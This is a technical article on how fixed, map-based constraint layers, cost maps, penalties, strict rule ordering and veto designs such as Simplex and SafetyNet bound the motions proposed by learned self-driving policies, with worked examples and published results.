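# Fixed map-based safety limits on learned driving policies

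## Learned driving policies, planners and cost maps

Engineers have traditionally written by hand the software that decides where a self-driving car goes next, and many still do. A learned policy is instead a trained model that proposes the car's next motion from sensor data or a description of the scene. The idea goes back at least to 1989, when a neural network named ALVINN followed rural roads.

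Developers don't specify what a learned policy should do in each situation, so some put fixed code between the policy and the car's controls. This code, called the constraint layer, applies limits from traffic rules and mapped hazards (walls, road edges, closed areas) to whatever the policy proposes. Its effectiveness depends on the information it receives from the rest of the car and on how much of that information comes from learned components.

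### From the sensors to the brakes

Cameras record images, radar measures distance and speed with radio waves, and lidar measures distance by timing laser pulses. Waymo's driverless taxis in the United States use all three. Localisation software then matches the sensor readings against a stored map to find the car's exact position. Perception software, now largely made up of neural networks, turns the same readings into a description of the scene, such as a cyclist's position and speed or a red light over a particular lane. Prediction software estimates where other road users may go.

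The learned policy makes a proposal, and the planner turns proposals and constraints into the trajectory that the vehicle will follow. A controller then converts the trajectory into steering, motor and brake commands. Much of the literature calls the trained model itself a planner, but reserving that word for the software that determines the final trajectory is clearer, because fixed code can affect the trajectory at that stage.

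A trajectory describes a car's path and when the car reaches each point on it. *SafetyNet* (Vitelli, Chang and colleagues, 2021), an early test of a learned policy on the streets of San Francisco, defines it as a sequence of states at equal time intervals. Each state gives the car's position, heading, speed, acceleration, path curvature and jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes). Timing matters because the same curve through a junction can be harmless or fatal depending on whether a crossing lorry has gone by. Since a trajectory is a list of numbers, ordinary code can test it regardless of how the policy produced it.

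*A Survey on End-to-End Autonomous Driving Training* (Xu, Cui et al., 2026) contrasts the older modular pipeline, where errors accumulate from one part to the next, with end-to-end systems, where a single trainable model covers everything from sensor data to driving action. An end-to-end model need not produce a list of objects, which can leave the constraint layer with little to check against. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* describes a large model that produces such a list, along with road elements and internal representations, and a separate onboard layer that verifies the trajectories the model generates. This is the company's account of its own product, and it gives no detail of the checks.

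### How a policy learns to drive

Learning has a clear appeal in dense traffic. Autoware's *Autonomous driving stack architecture*, part of the documentation for an open-source driving system for full-size vehicles, cites merging and giving way as manoeuvres that a model can learn from human driving data without anyone having to code them.

The usual method is imitation. Engineers record people driving and adjust the model's internal numbers, its weights, until the output resembles what the drivers did. Vitelli and colleagues trained theirs on 300 hours of driving in Palo Alto and San Francisco, by minimising this quantity:

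L = Σₜ ‖pₜ − p̂ₜ‖₁ + α‖kₜ‖₂ + β‖jₜ‖₂

Here pₜ is the pose (position and heading) that the model predicts for time t, and p̂ₜ is the target pose from the recording. The other two terms penalise sharp curvature k and jerk j, with weights α and β that the engineers choose. No term in the formula refers to a wall, a pedestrian or a red light. If the trained policy keeps off the kerb, it does so because the recorded drivers did and because its inputs included the map and the objects.

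With more training data, the policy imitated the drivers more closely. Its predicted position four seconds ahead was off by an average of 2.52 metres with five hours of data and 1.18 metres with 300 hours. But when Vitelli and colleagues let the 300-hour policy drive by itself in simulation, they counted 91.5 collisions per 1,000 miles. They used a strict definition, which included coming within five centimetres of an obstacle, another road user or the road boundary, but the rate is still far too high for public roads.

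A good part of the gap comes from the training method. *Imitation Learning for Autonomous Driving in CARLA* (2026), an experiment in an open driving simulator, describes the problem in terms of the situations the model meets. Training reduces the error in situations that the human driver visited. Once the model drives, its own small errors carry it to a slightly different position, perhaps half a metre nearer the kerb than any driver in the data. It has had less training there, so the next error is likely to be larger. This is usually called covariate shift, and *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) explains it at length. Vitelli and colleagues had already tried to reduce it by adding artificial disturbances to the training scenes.

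Reinforcement learning instead trains the policy by having it drive in a simulator. The policy receives rewards for progress and comfort and penalties for collisions, and the training procedure shifts its weights towards behaviour that earned more reward. Training therefore includes the situations that the policy's own mistakes lead to. However, somebody has to design the reward, and the simulator has to resemble real roads.

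In *Shift & Drift*, Canevaro, Yu and colleagues (2026) took driving policies trained on data from North America and Singapore and tested them, without further training, on 1,182 simulated scenes built from drone recordings of four German cities and San Francisco. The scores of the imitation-trained policies fell by up to 76%, so good results in familiar cities were a poor guide to results in the others. A rule-based planner also lost much of its score, mostly because it made less progress, but it had the fewest collisions. In a separate test that added random noise to the steering and acceleration commands, a policy trained by reinforcement learning lost at most 8%. These are composite scores in which one serious violation sets a whole scene to zero, so a 76% fall does not mean 76% more crashes.

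An engineer can hardly predict how a learned driving policy will behave from its code. The code describes a series of multiplications and additions that is the same whether the network drives well or badly. The network's behavior in a given scene depends on millions of weights, and no single weight stands for "stop at a wall". Anyone who has the weights and the exact input can run the model and see its output, but nobody can tell by inspection what it will output across all the scenes the car has yet to meet. A published model's developers may not know either. The Autoware Foundation lets anyone download its learned policy, *Diffusion Planner for Autoware*, and states that its performance on other vehicles and in other operational domains is "not publicly characterized".

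### What a stored map holds

The constraint layer needs facts about the road that do not depend on the policy, and many of them come from the stored map, which is far more detailed than a navigation map. According to Waymo (2020), staff first drive sensor-equipped cars down every street of a new area so that the lidar can build a three-dimensional picture. The company then processes this picture to add speed limits, lane lines and traffic lights, and tests the map before sending it to the fleet.

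Autoware's *Map component design* describes two map files for an open system. The point cloud map is a dense set of surface points, ideally 10 to 20 centimetres apart, and the car finds its position by matching its live lidar scan against them. The vector map records the shape and position of lanes, stop lines, crosswalks and traffic lights, as well as the direction of travel, right of way and speed limit for each piece of lane. The limit is a tag in kilometres per hour, which the map maker adds wherever a sign sets one, according to Autoware's *Category lane*.

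Maps represent solid objects as lines with a type. Autoware's *Category others* lists wall, fence and guard rail. When Autoware checks for people who might step into the road, it ignores pedestrians on the far side of these lines, so a map entry can relax the car's behaviour as well as restrict it. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049* (2024), filed with the American road safety regulator, describes a related entry, the "hard road edge", as the line that should separate the drivable surface from a permanent object such as a pole.

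### From the stored map to a cost map

A list of lines is hard to search quickly, so many systems convert it into a cost map, a grid or set of regions around the vehicle in which each place is either assigned a penalty for driving there or marked as off limits. The cost map in the open-source Robot Operating System (ROS) is probably the easiest to study, although its users mostly run it on robots much smaller than a car.

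ROS Wiki's *costmap_2d* describes the grid as a stack of layers. The static layer copies walls and other fixed obstacles from the stored map. The obstacle layer adds current sensor data. When a laser beam reflects off something, the software marks that cell as occupied and clears the cells the beam crossed on its way. The inflation layer then adds a safety margin around every occupied cell, so that a planner can treat the robot as a single point and still leave room for its body. Nav2's *Costmap 2D*, the documentation for the current version, also describes filters on top of the stack that can, for instance, make a mapped zone impassable or lower the robot's speed in it.

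Each cell ends up with a number from 0 to 255. The current source file, Nav2's *cost_values.hpp*, fixes the special ones:

| Value | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 0 | free |
| 253 | the robot's centre cannot be here without its body touching an obstacle |
| 254 | lethal: an obstacle fills this cell |
| 255 | unknown: no information |

Values from 1 to 252 are prices. Inside the margin the inflation layer computes them as

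cost = 252 × exp(−s(d − r))

where d is the distance to the nearest obstacle, r is the robot's inscribed radius (for a car, half its width) and s sets how steeply the price falls. An older note on the ROS Wiki gives 254 where the current code has 253, which would shift every price by a trifle.

Suppose a car 2.2 metres wide enters an alley from the bottom of the grid below. Each cell is one metre across, much coarser than in practice, s is 1 per metre, and the margin extends to two metres. Columns A and G are walls from the stored map. The lidar has also detected a stack of crates at E3 that is not in the map.

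| | A | B | C | D | E | F | G |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | 254 | 253 | 102 | 0 | 255 | 253 | 254 |
| **2** | 254 | 253 | 102 | 184 | 253 | 253 | 254 |
| **3** | 254 | 253 | 102 | 253 | 254 | 253 | 254 |
| **4** | 254 | 253 | 102 | 184 | 253 | 253 | 254 |
| **5** | 254 | 253 | 102 | 0 | 102 | 253 | 254 |

In row 3 the centre of the car fits only in column C, with about 40 centimetres to spare on either side. Because the car is longer than it is wide, the planner still has to check its full outline there if the car is at an angle. Cell E1 is unknown because the stored map has no entry for it and the crates hide it from the sensors. The settings determine whether a car may enter an unknown cell. They also determine how to treat a cell with a cost like 184, which some planners treat as passable and others as impassable. The order of the layers can also matter, because by default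 a later layer in Nav2 may overwrite an earlier one. The engineer has to choose another setting to always keep the highest cost.

Full-size cars use the same inputs, though not always in a grid. Autoware's *costmap_generator* combines the stored map with detected objects and raw lidar points, but it is used for parking. For road driving, the design in Autoware's *Detailed architectural interface* checks each trajectory proposed by a learned policy directly against the vehicle's physical limits, the map boundaries it must not cross, the traffic lights and the crosswalks. The design includes this check on the grounds that a neural network is a black box whose output is hard to verify any other way. The code for the check exists, but according to Autoware's *Architecture 2.0*, version 2.0.0 does not yet launch it.

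### How much of the layer is free of learning

A constraint layer can depend on a trained model even though it is often described as "non-learned". For example, the rule that a car must not cross the stop line at a red light is a few lines of code. The stored map supplies the position of the stop line and which light governs which lane, while a camera and a trained recogniser supply the light's current colour. If the map or the detected colour is wrong, the code enforces the rule in the wrong place or at the wrong time.

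The rules are the part a person can read and check in full. Aurora, a developer of self-driving lorries, calls some clear provisions of the traffic code "invariants" that every driver must obey, and such provisions can readily be written as code. Because the rules are not learned, retraining the policy cannot change them.

Once engineers have approved a map and loaded it into the car, it is as fixed as the code, but machine learning may well have helped to make it. Waymo's cars detect changes in the road and upload them, and by 2020 the company had automated most of the map updating, with its mapping team checking some of the changes. Waymo says its newer model produces detailed maps itself. The policy may also read the map that the constraint layer relies on, as Autoware's Diffusion Planner does. If that map omits a wall, the error affects both the policy and the layer, so the layer is not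 an independent check there.

Live detections depend most on learning. A laser return can mark a cell as occupied without a neural network, which is presumably why Autoware's cost map accepts raw lidar points for obstacles that perception cannot identify as objects. Most other live inputs do need a neural network. For example, it takes a trained model to recognize a pedestrian or a plastic bag in a camera image. In the cars Waymo recalled in 2024, perception also gave each object a damage score, and a low score was one of the conditions under which a car could hit a pole.

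Only the rules written as code involve no learning. They can forbid a motion however strongly the policy favours it, because they test only the trajectory. But they test it against a model of the street built partly from a map and partly from trained perception. Can such a layer limit what a learned policy does, and under what conditions?

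## Cost penalties and hard limits

A constraint layer bounds a learned policy if, for every output the policy could give, the motion that the car executes lies in the permitted set, meaning the motions that the layer allows at that moment. In symbols, let s be everything the layer receives at a given moment (the stored map, the car's position, the current detections) and y the policy's output. E(s, y) is the motion that the car then executes and P(s) is the permitted set. The layer bounds the policy if

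E(s, y) ∈ P(s) for every s and every y.

A bound must hold for every output y, including outputs that training has made very unlikely and the outputs of a faulty or retrained policy. A million test kilometres without a violation cover only the outputs that the policy gave on those kilometres. Because a bound holds for every output, engineers can establish it without knowing anything about the policy.

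The definition doesn't require the permitted set to be correct. If the map lacks a wall, P(s) may contain a trajectory that runs into it. The definition also doesn't require good driving, since a car that stays parked satisfies it as long as standing still is permitted.

A hard limit can meet the definition because the code removes forbidden motions before it compares costs. Many planners use penalties instead. They add up the costs of each candidate motion (time, discomfort, closeness to obstacles, perhaps a score from the learned policy), add a penalty if the motion enters a marked hazard, and choose the motion with the lowest total.

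### How large a penalty has to be

Suppose a route through a marked hazard costs 20 before any penalty and a detour costs 150. A penalty of 100 raises the cost of the hazardous route to 120, so the planner still chooses it.

| Penalty | Route through the hazard | Detour | Planner chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 20 + 100 = 120 | 150 | hazard |
| 200 | 20 + 200 = 220 | 150 | detour |
| 200, after a learned term reprices the detour | 20 + 200 = 220 | 400 | hazard |

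Raising the penalty to 200 reverses the choice. But suppose part of the cost comes from a learned model that assigns high costs to paths human drivers rarely took, and in one scene it raises the cost of the detour to 400. The route through the hazard then has the lowest cost again, even though the hazard is still on the map and still carries its penalty.

In general, let c(m) be the cost of a motion m before the penalty, and c* the cost of the cheapest permitted motion. A penalty p keeps the planner out of the hazard only if

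p > c* − c(m) for every forbidden motion m.

The right-hand side is what the planner would save by breaking the limit, so the penalty has to exceed the largest saving that any forbidden motion can bring. In the table, that saving is 130 at first and 380 after the learned term changes. If the learned term has no upper bound, the policy could give an output that makes the saving larger than whatever finite penalty the engineers pick, so the penalty can't guarantee that the planner will stay within the limit.

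Capping the learned term avoids this problem. If fixed code clips it to between 0 and 100, and all the other costs together can differ by at most 300 between two motions, then any penalty above 400 rules out a forbidden motion, provided that a permitted one is among the candidates. This bound is awkward to maintain, because anyone who adds or rescales a cost term has to recalculate it. Some ordinary costs also need a cap, such as the cost of waiting behind a closed road, which grows for as long as the car waits.

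Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, raise a related objection to training neural networks with fixed penalties. Lowering a penalty coefficient relaxes a requirement but looks like routine tuning, whereas moving a stated limit is a visible change that others can check and contest. Lowering a planner's cost weights seems to pose the same problem, because engineers adjust them all the time for reasons unrelated to hazards.

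### Penalties that grow with the violation

The two approaches above are all-or-nothing, but a car can cross a road edge by only a few centimetres. Many planners therefore apply a penalty proportional to the size of the violation or to its square.

If each metre over the edge reduces the planner's cost by 10 units, a linear penalty of more than 10 per metre keeps the car from crossing, because any violation adds more than it saves. With a squared penalty of weight w, the planner minimises −10x + wx², where x is the distance over the edge, and the minimum is at x = 5/w. A weight of 100 puts the car five centimetres over the edge, and a weight of 10,000 puts it half a millimetre over. No finite weight reduces the distance to zero, because the squared penalty is smaller than the saving for very small violations.

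*Weight Certificates for Convex Multi-Objective MPC*, by Hajieghrary, Walter and colleagues (2026) at the lorry-automation company Torc, proves a general version of this. (MPC, or model predictive control, plans by re-solving an optimisation problem every fraction of a second.) A linear penalty can enforce the limit with a finite weight. If relaxing the limit would improve the plan's score, a squared penalty leaves some violation at any finite weight, and that violation shrinks roughly as one over the weight.

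Going half a millimetre over the edge is harmless, and engineers can draw the line a little further in. But the distance also depends on the saving. If a learned term raised the saving from 10 to 1,000 per metre, a squared penalty of weight 100 would let the car go five metres over the edge. The linear penalty also depends on the saving, because its weight has to exceed the largest rate of saving in any state the car could reach. *Receding-horizon Stochastic Model Predictive Control with Hard Input Constraints* (2015), a paper on control under random disturbances, states this condition and notes that it is hard to compute.

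The earlier results hold for convex problems, in which a blend of two acceptable solutions is also acceptable. Driving problems may not be convex. For example, a car may be able to pass a parked van on the left or on the right, but the average of the two paths goes through the van. In such cases, the rate of saving near the limit is not enough to set the penalty, which has to exceed the total saving, as it did with the detour.

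Ramirez and colleagues give an example in which a weighted sum never finds the right answer. The task is to minimise cos x, for x between 0 and π/2, while keeping sin x below some limit between 0 and 1. If the planner minimises cos x + c·sin x instead, any c below 1 sends x to π/2, which breaks the limit, and any c above 1 sends it to 0, which is far more cautious than necessary. Their criticism applies to sums that penalise the constrained quantity even while it is within its limit, not to penalties on the violation alone. A cost map that penalises closeness to a wall resembles the first kind, and could make a car either squeeze past the wall or refuse a usable road.

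### Very large penalties

One response is to make the penalty very large. Another paper from the same group, *Real-Time Rulebook-Aware Nonlinear MPC for Autonomous Driving with Priority-Biased Tiered Slacks* (Hajieghrary, Walter and colleagues, 2026), weighted squared violations by 100,000,000 for safety, 100,000 for traffic rules, 100 for comfort and 1 for efficiency. Only the physical limits on acceleration, steering and speed were hard constraints. The planner could still relax the collision-avoidance and road-edge constraints, at the largest penalty.

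In 150 simulated scenes based on Waymo recordings, the planner relaxed its collision margin on 2.5% of time steps and its road-edge margin on 4.9%. The margins include a three-metre buffer around other road users, so these figures are not crash rates. A separate evaluator scored the car's compliance with the drivable-surface rule at 97.9%, compared with 100% for the recorded human drivers. The simulator supplied the true position of everything, so faulty perception cannot explain the difference.

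The size of the weights only partly explains the lapses. The planner used simplified versions of the evaluator's rules, and most of the lapses came in difficult scenes where it had moved far from the recorded path. But Hajieghrary and colleagues state that a large enough lower-priority benefit can outweigh a higher-priority rule, and that squared penalties are close to zero for small violations. They chose the squared form because their solver ran more reliably with it.

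A huge penalty on hazards does little good if comfort has an equally large one. With all four weights set to 100,000,000, average compliance with the safety and traffic rules fell to 1.03 percentage points below that of the recorded drivers, compared with 0.04 points below for the separated weights.

Penalties also have a practical ceiling because computers store numbers with limited precision. In ordinary 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, 100,000,000 + 3 rounds to 100,000,000, so two motions that both carry the penalty can receive the same score even if one is clearly better. The 2015 control paper describes the same problem in optimisers, where changes in the rest of the objective are no longer discernible beyond some penalty weight.

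The ROS cost map described earlier avoids this problem if the planner's code excludes cells with the lethal value, 254, from every path, which makes that value a hard limit. If a planner only added up the cell values along each path, 254 would be a penalty barely higher than 252, and a short path through a wall could have a lower total than a long path around it.

### Strict priority ordering

A planner can also compare trajectories one rule at a time instead of adding all the costs together. *Rule-based Evaluation and Optimal Control for Autonomous Driving* (2021) describes a version of this. The planner starts with the highest-priority rules that the trajectories break and prefers the trajectory with the smaller violation. It moves to the next rules down only if the trajectories tie, and it considers ordinary costs, including any learned term, last.

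If avoiding mapped hazards is the top rule, the planner chooses the detour in the example whether its penalty is 150, 400 or four million. Strict ordering therefore enforces the limit whenever at least one candidate obeys that rule. If every candidate breaks it, the planner picks the smallest violation, which is still a forbidden motion. If another rule ranks above the hazard rule, the planner may enter the hazard to obey the higher rule. The ranking therefore has to be right, and the filing for a June 2026 recall over construction zones cites wrong prioritisation among hazards as the cause.

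Strict ordering takes almost no computation for a planner that picks from a short list of trajectories, since the code only has to sort the list. It takes much more for a planner that computes the best trajectory by optimisation. With tiers for safety, law and comfort, that planner has to solve four problems in sequence, ten or more times a second. Engineers therefore try to imitate the ordering with a single weighted sum, typically with weights such as 100, 10 and 1.

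Hajieghrary and colleagues worked out when this imitation is exact and then tested how long a correct set of weights stays correct. They sampled moments 2.5 seconds apart from 14 kinds of driving scene. For each kind, no single set of weights worked at every sampled moment. They then examined one episode, in which the car followed a slow vehicle, at intervals of a tenth of a second. Of 82 sets of weights that were correct at one moment, only nine were still correct at the next.

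The other 73 would not necessarily have caused a collision. The test was whether the weighted sum reproduced the strict ordering exactly, including comfort, and some of the errors they traced were in the comfort weight. The experiments were also run in simulation, with a simplified model of the car's motion. Still, the right weights evidently depend on which limits matter at that moment, and in traffic this changes constantly. I don't expect weights fixed in advance to substitute for a strict ordering, and the experiments give little reason to expect it.

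### Limits used only in training

Developers can also put the limit into the reward during training and leave the car to drive without it. Sun, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *RefineDrive*, did this with particular care. They gave each trajectory the reward

R = 2F + (1 − 0.5F)S + 0.25FP

where F is 1 if a simulator finds the trajectory safe and 0 otherwise, S is a graded safety score and P measures progress, both between 0 and 1. An unsafe trajectory earns at most 1 and a safe one at least 2, so no amount of progress can make an unsafe trajectory the better one. Within the reward, the condition on penalty size holds.

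The reward is used only during training. The finished policy plans four seconds of driving from a front camera image, the car's own state and its recent path, and no code checks the result. On the test scenes, it scored 98.7 out of 100 for avoiding at-fault collisions. Its score for staying on the drivable area rose from 95.8 before the extra training to 98.2 after it, but some trajectories still left the road. The extra training made the policy less likely to propose such trajectories but did not prevent it from doing so.

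A learned cost derived from traffic rules has the same limitation, even when the planner uses it on the road. In *Predictive Traffic Rule Compliance using Reinforcement Learning*, Huang, Mair and colleagues (2025) trained a critic, a network that estimates how much reward will follow from a given state. The reward gave progress a weight of 8 and the degree of compliance with a German motorway rule a weight of 10. They trained separately on three rules: keeping a safe distance, not driving faster than traffic to the left, and staying in the right-hand lane at a no-overtaking sign.

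The planner generates a set of two-second trajectories, discards those that are physically impossible or cause a collision, and ranks the rest by a cost that includes the critic's estimate. The collision check is therefore a hard limit, though it relies on the planner's predictions, while the traffic rules only affect the ranking. If the critic underestimates the trouble a trajectory will cause, or another cost outweighs its estimate, the planner can choose a trajectory that breaks a rule.

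The critic can predict violations that a short-range check would miss. A car overtaking a long lorry may obey the no-overtaking rule for the next two seconds and still have no room to move back before the sign. In the test with a sign at 300 metres, the critic's values began to fall at about 230 metres, compared with 250 for a baseline that evaluated the rule directly. They also fell earlier in the left lane, where the car needs more time to move over. But Huang and colleagues present these results as heatmaps and don't measure how often the planner obeyed the rules. The critic's predictions for the rule about traffic to the left were also unstable. Huang and colleagues note that for simple rules such as speed limits, a planner can filter out options that break the rule, which would be a hard limit.

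### When a penalty is the better choice

Penalties are useful because a planner with only hard limits may find that no motion satisfies them all, for example when another car cuts in and takes away the required gap. With penalties, the planner can still return a motion. *Embedded Online Optimization for Model Predictive Control at Megahertz Rates* (2013) describes them as a common remedy for this problem, and notes that a suitable penalty leaves the controller's behaviour unchanged whenever it can satisfy all the constraints.

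The argument is sound if the penalty for breaking a limit exceeds any reduction in other costs that breaking it could bring. Engineers can sometimes show this for a controller whose cost terms they wrote themselves. They can't show it when the cost includes an uncapped learned term, because that term could favor a forbidden motion by more than the penalty. The planner may then break a limit in normal driving, even when a permitted motion is available.

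Penalties also let a car break a limit when obeying it would be worse. A car stuck behind a broken-down lorry may have to cross a lane line briefly, and a hard limit on crossing would leave it there. This is a good reason to use penalties for lane lines, comfort and other limits that a careful driver would sometimes break. It is a much weaker reason to use a penalty, rather than a hard limit, for driving into a mapped wall. Hitting the wall slowly is better than hitting a pedestrian, but the car faces that choice only when it has no permitted motion left.

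A planner can keep the advantages of both hard limits and penalties by applying the limits first. It discards every forbidden motion and lets the learned policy influence the choice among the rest. If no motion remains, it ranks the forbidden ones by expected harm, using penalties that exclude the learned term. The learned term therefore cannot make the planner choose a forbidden motion over a permitted one.

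## Three ways to apply the limits: choosing, vetoing and correcting

A planner can discard forbidden motions and rank the rest only if it has several to choose from. Many learned policies give it a single trajectory, and some give it a single command for the steering and pedals. The constraint layer can then veto a forbidden proposal and replace it with a fallback manoeuvre, or correct the proposal by changing it to the nearest permitted one.

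*Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) reviews 47 papers on reinforcement learning with hard safety guarantees and finds all three designs. It calls choosing "action masking", vetoing "action replacement" and correcting "action projection". Each design relies on a fixed function that checks a motion against a model of the system and its surroundings. The function may reject safe motions, but it must never accept an unsafe one. If it meets that condition and at least one motion always passes, the policy cannot make the system unsafe under any of the designs.

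Krasowski and colleagues also tested the designs on two simulated tasks, balancing a pendulum and stabilising a small drone. Every design kept the system safe, and replacement performed best on average across five learning algorithms. These tasks are much simpler than driving, where nobody has a complete model of the surroundings, so the ranking may not hold for cars.

### Choosing from several proposals

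```
candidates = propose(scene)                     # learned
permitted  = candidates that pass every hard limit
if permitted is empty: return fallback
return the member of permitted with the best score   # learned
```

Aurora's self-driving lorries use a design of this kind, which the company calls proposer-ranker. Bagnell (2024) gives the company's own account in *AI Alignment*. Software proposes a broad set of possible behaviours, ranks them and starts to follow the best one. It repeats this many times a second as new sensor data arrive. Some limits apply when the software generates the proposals. For example, it leaves out trajectories that the lorry's steering, throttle and brakes could not produce. More complicated requirements, such as not avoiding one collision by causing another, apply in the ranking.

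Most of the ranking is learned. Aurora trains a reward function so that the trajectories that expert drivers chose come out as the most probable. In the usual form of this method, the probability of a trajectory τ is

P(τ) = exp(R(τ)) / Σ exp(R(τ′))

where R is the learned reward and the sum runs over all the proposals. Suppose there are three proposals and the reward function wrongly favours the one that leaves the road:

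| Proposal | Learned reward | Probability before removal | Probability after removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the road | 3 | 67% | 0 |
| Brake behind the car ahead | 2 | 24% | 73% |
| Change lane | 1 | 9% | 27% |

Removing the forbidden trajectory sets its probability to zero and rescales the others. Krasowski and colleagues define masking for a finite list in the same way. The last column would stay the same even if the forbidden trajectory's reward were 300.

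The ranking also applies Aurora's invariants, the fixed rules mentioned earlier. Many cover situations so rare that there may be no expert demonstration to learn from, such as a vehicle driving the wrong way on a motorway. Bagnell doesn't state whether the ranking removes a proposal that breaks an invariant or only lowers its score. In a footnote he compares invariants to the computer-science term for a property that holds throughout a program's execution, which suggests that the ranking removes the proposal. But if it only lowers the score, the learned reward might outweigh the penalty.

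The post also doesn't list all the invariants, give the number of proposals or explain what the lorry does if every proposal breaks an invariant. That could happen because Aurora also uses human driving data to learn which proposals to produce. If none of them brakes hard enough, the filter may reject them all. Fixed code can reduce this risk by adding a few stopping trajectories to every list of proposals.

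### Vetoing a single proposal

```
proposal = policy(scene)                        # learned
if proposal passes every hard limit: return proposal
return fallback                                 # not learned
```

The Simplex pattern combines a high-performance controller that nobody has shown to be safe, a simple safe controller, and a monitor that decides which of them is in charge. Engineers have to design the monitor's switching rule separately for each system. According to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025), engineers first proposed the pattern for testing new and complex controllers on safety-critical systems. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) recommends it for learned controllers because it limits what they may do without requiring anyone to verify them.

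The monitor has to switch to the safe controller while that controller can still prevent a collision. Suppose a car travels at 20 metres per second and its safe controller brakes at 4 metres per second squared. The car needs 50 metres to stop, so the monitor must switch before the car is within 50 metres of a stationary obstacle. If the engineers can prove only 3 metres per second squared of braking on that road, the monitor must allow about 67 metres and switch away from the learned policy earlier.

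In *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) say the main limit on Simplex is that the learned controller can operate only within the region from which engineers can certify that the safe controller will recover. They therefore gave a mobile robot several safe controllers and calculated the region while the robot was running, based on the conditions. The robot stayed safe when they injected faults and when an imitation-trained controller was driving.

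Driving versions of the pattern check more than the distance to the next obstacle. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) lists future collisions, the space other road users could reach, the road boundary and whether a fallback would still be feasible. The last check is central to proving that a fallback keeps the car safe.

### SafetyNet

In SafetyNet, Vitelli and colleagues combined their imitation-trained policy with a fallback layer of fixed rules. The layer checks each trajectory in three ways:

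- **Physical limits:** jerk, acceleration, curvature and the rate of steering must stay within bounds that the engineers obtained from vehicle tests.
- **Traffic rules:** the trajectory must not run a stop sign or red light, violate the right of way or leave the drivable surface.
- **Collisions:** the car's planned positions must not overlap the predicted positions of other road users, and the gaps to them must be large enough in distance and time.

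The car follows the policy's trajectory if it passes every check. Otherwise, the layer generates a set of trajectories aligned with the lane, which hold a speed, keep a distance or make an emergency stop. It runs the same checks on these and picks the passing trajectory τᵢ closest to the policy's proposal τ̄:

τ = argmin ‖τ̄ − τᵢ‖₂

The proposal therefore affects which replacement the car follows, but it cannot add a failing trajectory to the list. Vitelli and colleagues don't specify what the car does if no candidate passes.

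They ran the policy trained on 300 hours of demonstrations in simulation, with and without the layer, using another 80 hours of recordings as test scenes. These are the events per 1,000 miles:

| Event | Policy alone | With fallback layer | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collisions | 91.5 | 4.6 | −95% |
| Close calls | 74.5 | 45.0 | −40% |
| Harsh braking | 312.8 | 24.2 | −92% |
| Passiveness | 213.9 | 277.0 | +29.5% |

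Passiveness means driving much more slowly than the human driver did in the same scene and falling behind.

The layer most often intervened because the proposal left the drivable surface or entered another road user's predicted path. Vitelli and colleagues reviewed the cases and found that the policy cut corners and did not adequately account for the size of large vehicles such as buses.

The 95% figure compares the learned policy alone with the policy and the layer together. Vitelli and colleagues did not test the layer's own lane-aligned fallback trajectories without the policy, so the result doesn't show how much the policy contributed to safety. It may have contributed little, since collisions stayed close to zero with the layer on even when the policy had far less training data and drove badly by itself. An effective safety layer should have this effect, but the result also suggests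 that a car driving on the fallback trajectories alone might have had few collisions. The reason to use the learned policy would then be how well it handles traffic, and a comparison with a conventional planner would have tested that.

The comparison also cannot show how the layer performs when the map is wrong. The test scenes consisted of the maps and perception output that the cars had recorded. A wall missing from that record would also have been missing from the layer's checks and probably from the collision count. The simulated traffic could also slow down to avoid hitting the car, so the collision rates with and without the layer may both be too low.

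Some failures got past the layer even in these conditions. In one, the policy brought the car close to the line dividing it from oncoming traffic through several proposed trajectories in a row. The layer permitted each one because it had no limit on closeness to a lane boundary. An oncoming vehicle then suddenly changed speed, and from there the fallback could not keep a comfortable distance from it.

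Vitelli and colleagues also drove more than 150 miles in central San Francisco with safety drivers on board, and the fallback layer was in control about 7.9% of the time. The test showed that the arrangement could run on a real car in dense traffic, but it was too short to confirm the rate of 4.6 collisions per 1,000 miles, at which fewer than one collision would be expected in 150 miles.

A practical objection to vetoing is that the list of checks keeps growing. Aurora predicts that developers who patch rules onto the output of an end-to-end model will end up with an "unmaintainable quagmire of code", though it has a commercial interest in saying so because it sells a competing design. SafetyNet managed with four traffic rules, but it drove in only one city and had safety drivers. The objection applies most to rules that engineers add after each new mistake by the policy, and less to a general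 rule such as a ban on leaving the drivable surface, which covers many different mistakes.

### Validation layers at Waymo and NVIDIA

Waymo (2026) says the validation layer in its taxis tests every proposed trajectory against hard physical constraints and traffic laws. But the company also calls the layer "AI-based" and lists reinforcement learning among its techniques. The constraints may be fixed, but at least part of the system that applies them is evidently learned, so Waymo is not an example of a purely rule-based veto.

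The layer also may not be fully independent of the model it checks. According to Waymo's December 2025 post, the model that generates the car's trajectories also produces signals for validating them. If the model overlooks a barrier, the same error could affect both the trajectory and the validation signals. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) describes the general problem that redundant components with learned parts can fail together, a risk engineers reduce by using different algorithms or kinds of sensor. Waymo doesn't disclose in its post how often the layer rejects a trajectory or what the car does after a rejection.

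NVIDIA, which sells driving computers and software to carmakers, has described a veto design that uses a second complete driving system as the fallback. In a diagram by NVIDIA (2025), sensor data go both to an end-to-end model and to a modular stack that does its own perception, prediction and planning in separate modules. The car's controller receives either a validated plan from the end-to-end model or a fallback plan from the modular stack. An NVIDIA product page calls the modular stack "safety-certified".

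The trigger for the switch matters as much as the fallback. TechInformed's *CES 2026 Nvidia's Jensen Huang unveils autonomous vehicle and robotics push* (2026) quotes Huang, NVIDIA's chief executive, as saying that an evaluator returns control to a simpler guardrail system when the system is "not very confident" in a situation. If low confidence were the only trigger, the evaluator would miss mistakes the system made confidently. There are probably other triggers, since the 2025 diagram also includes "safety guardrails". A June 2026 post by NVIDIA also describes "deterministic, rule-based functions" that include automatic emergency braking.

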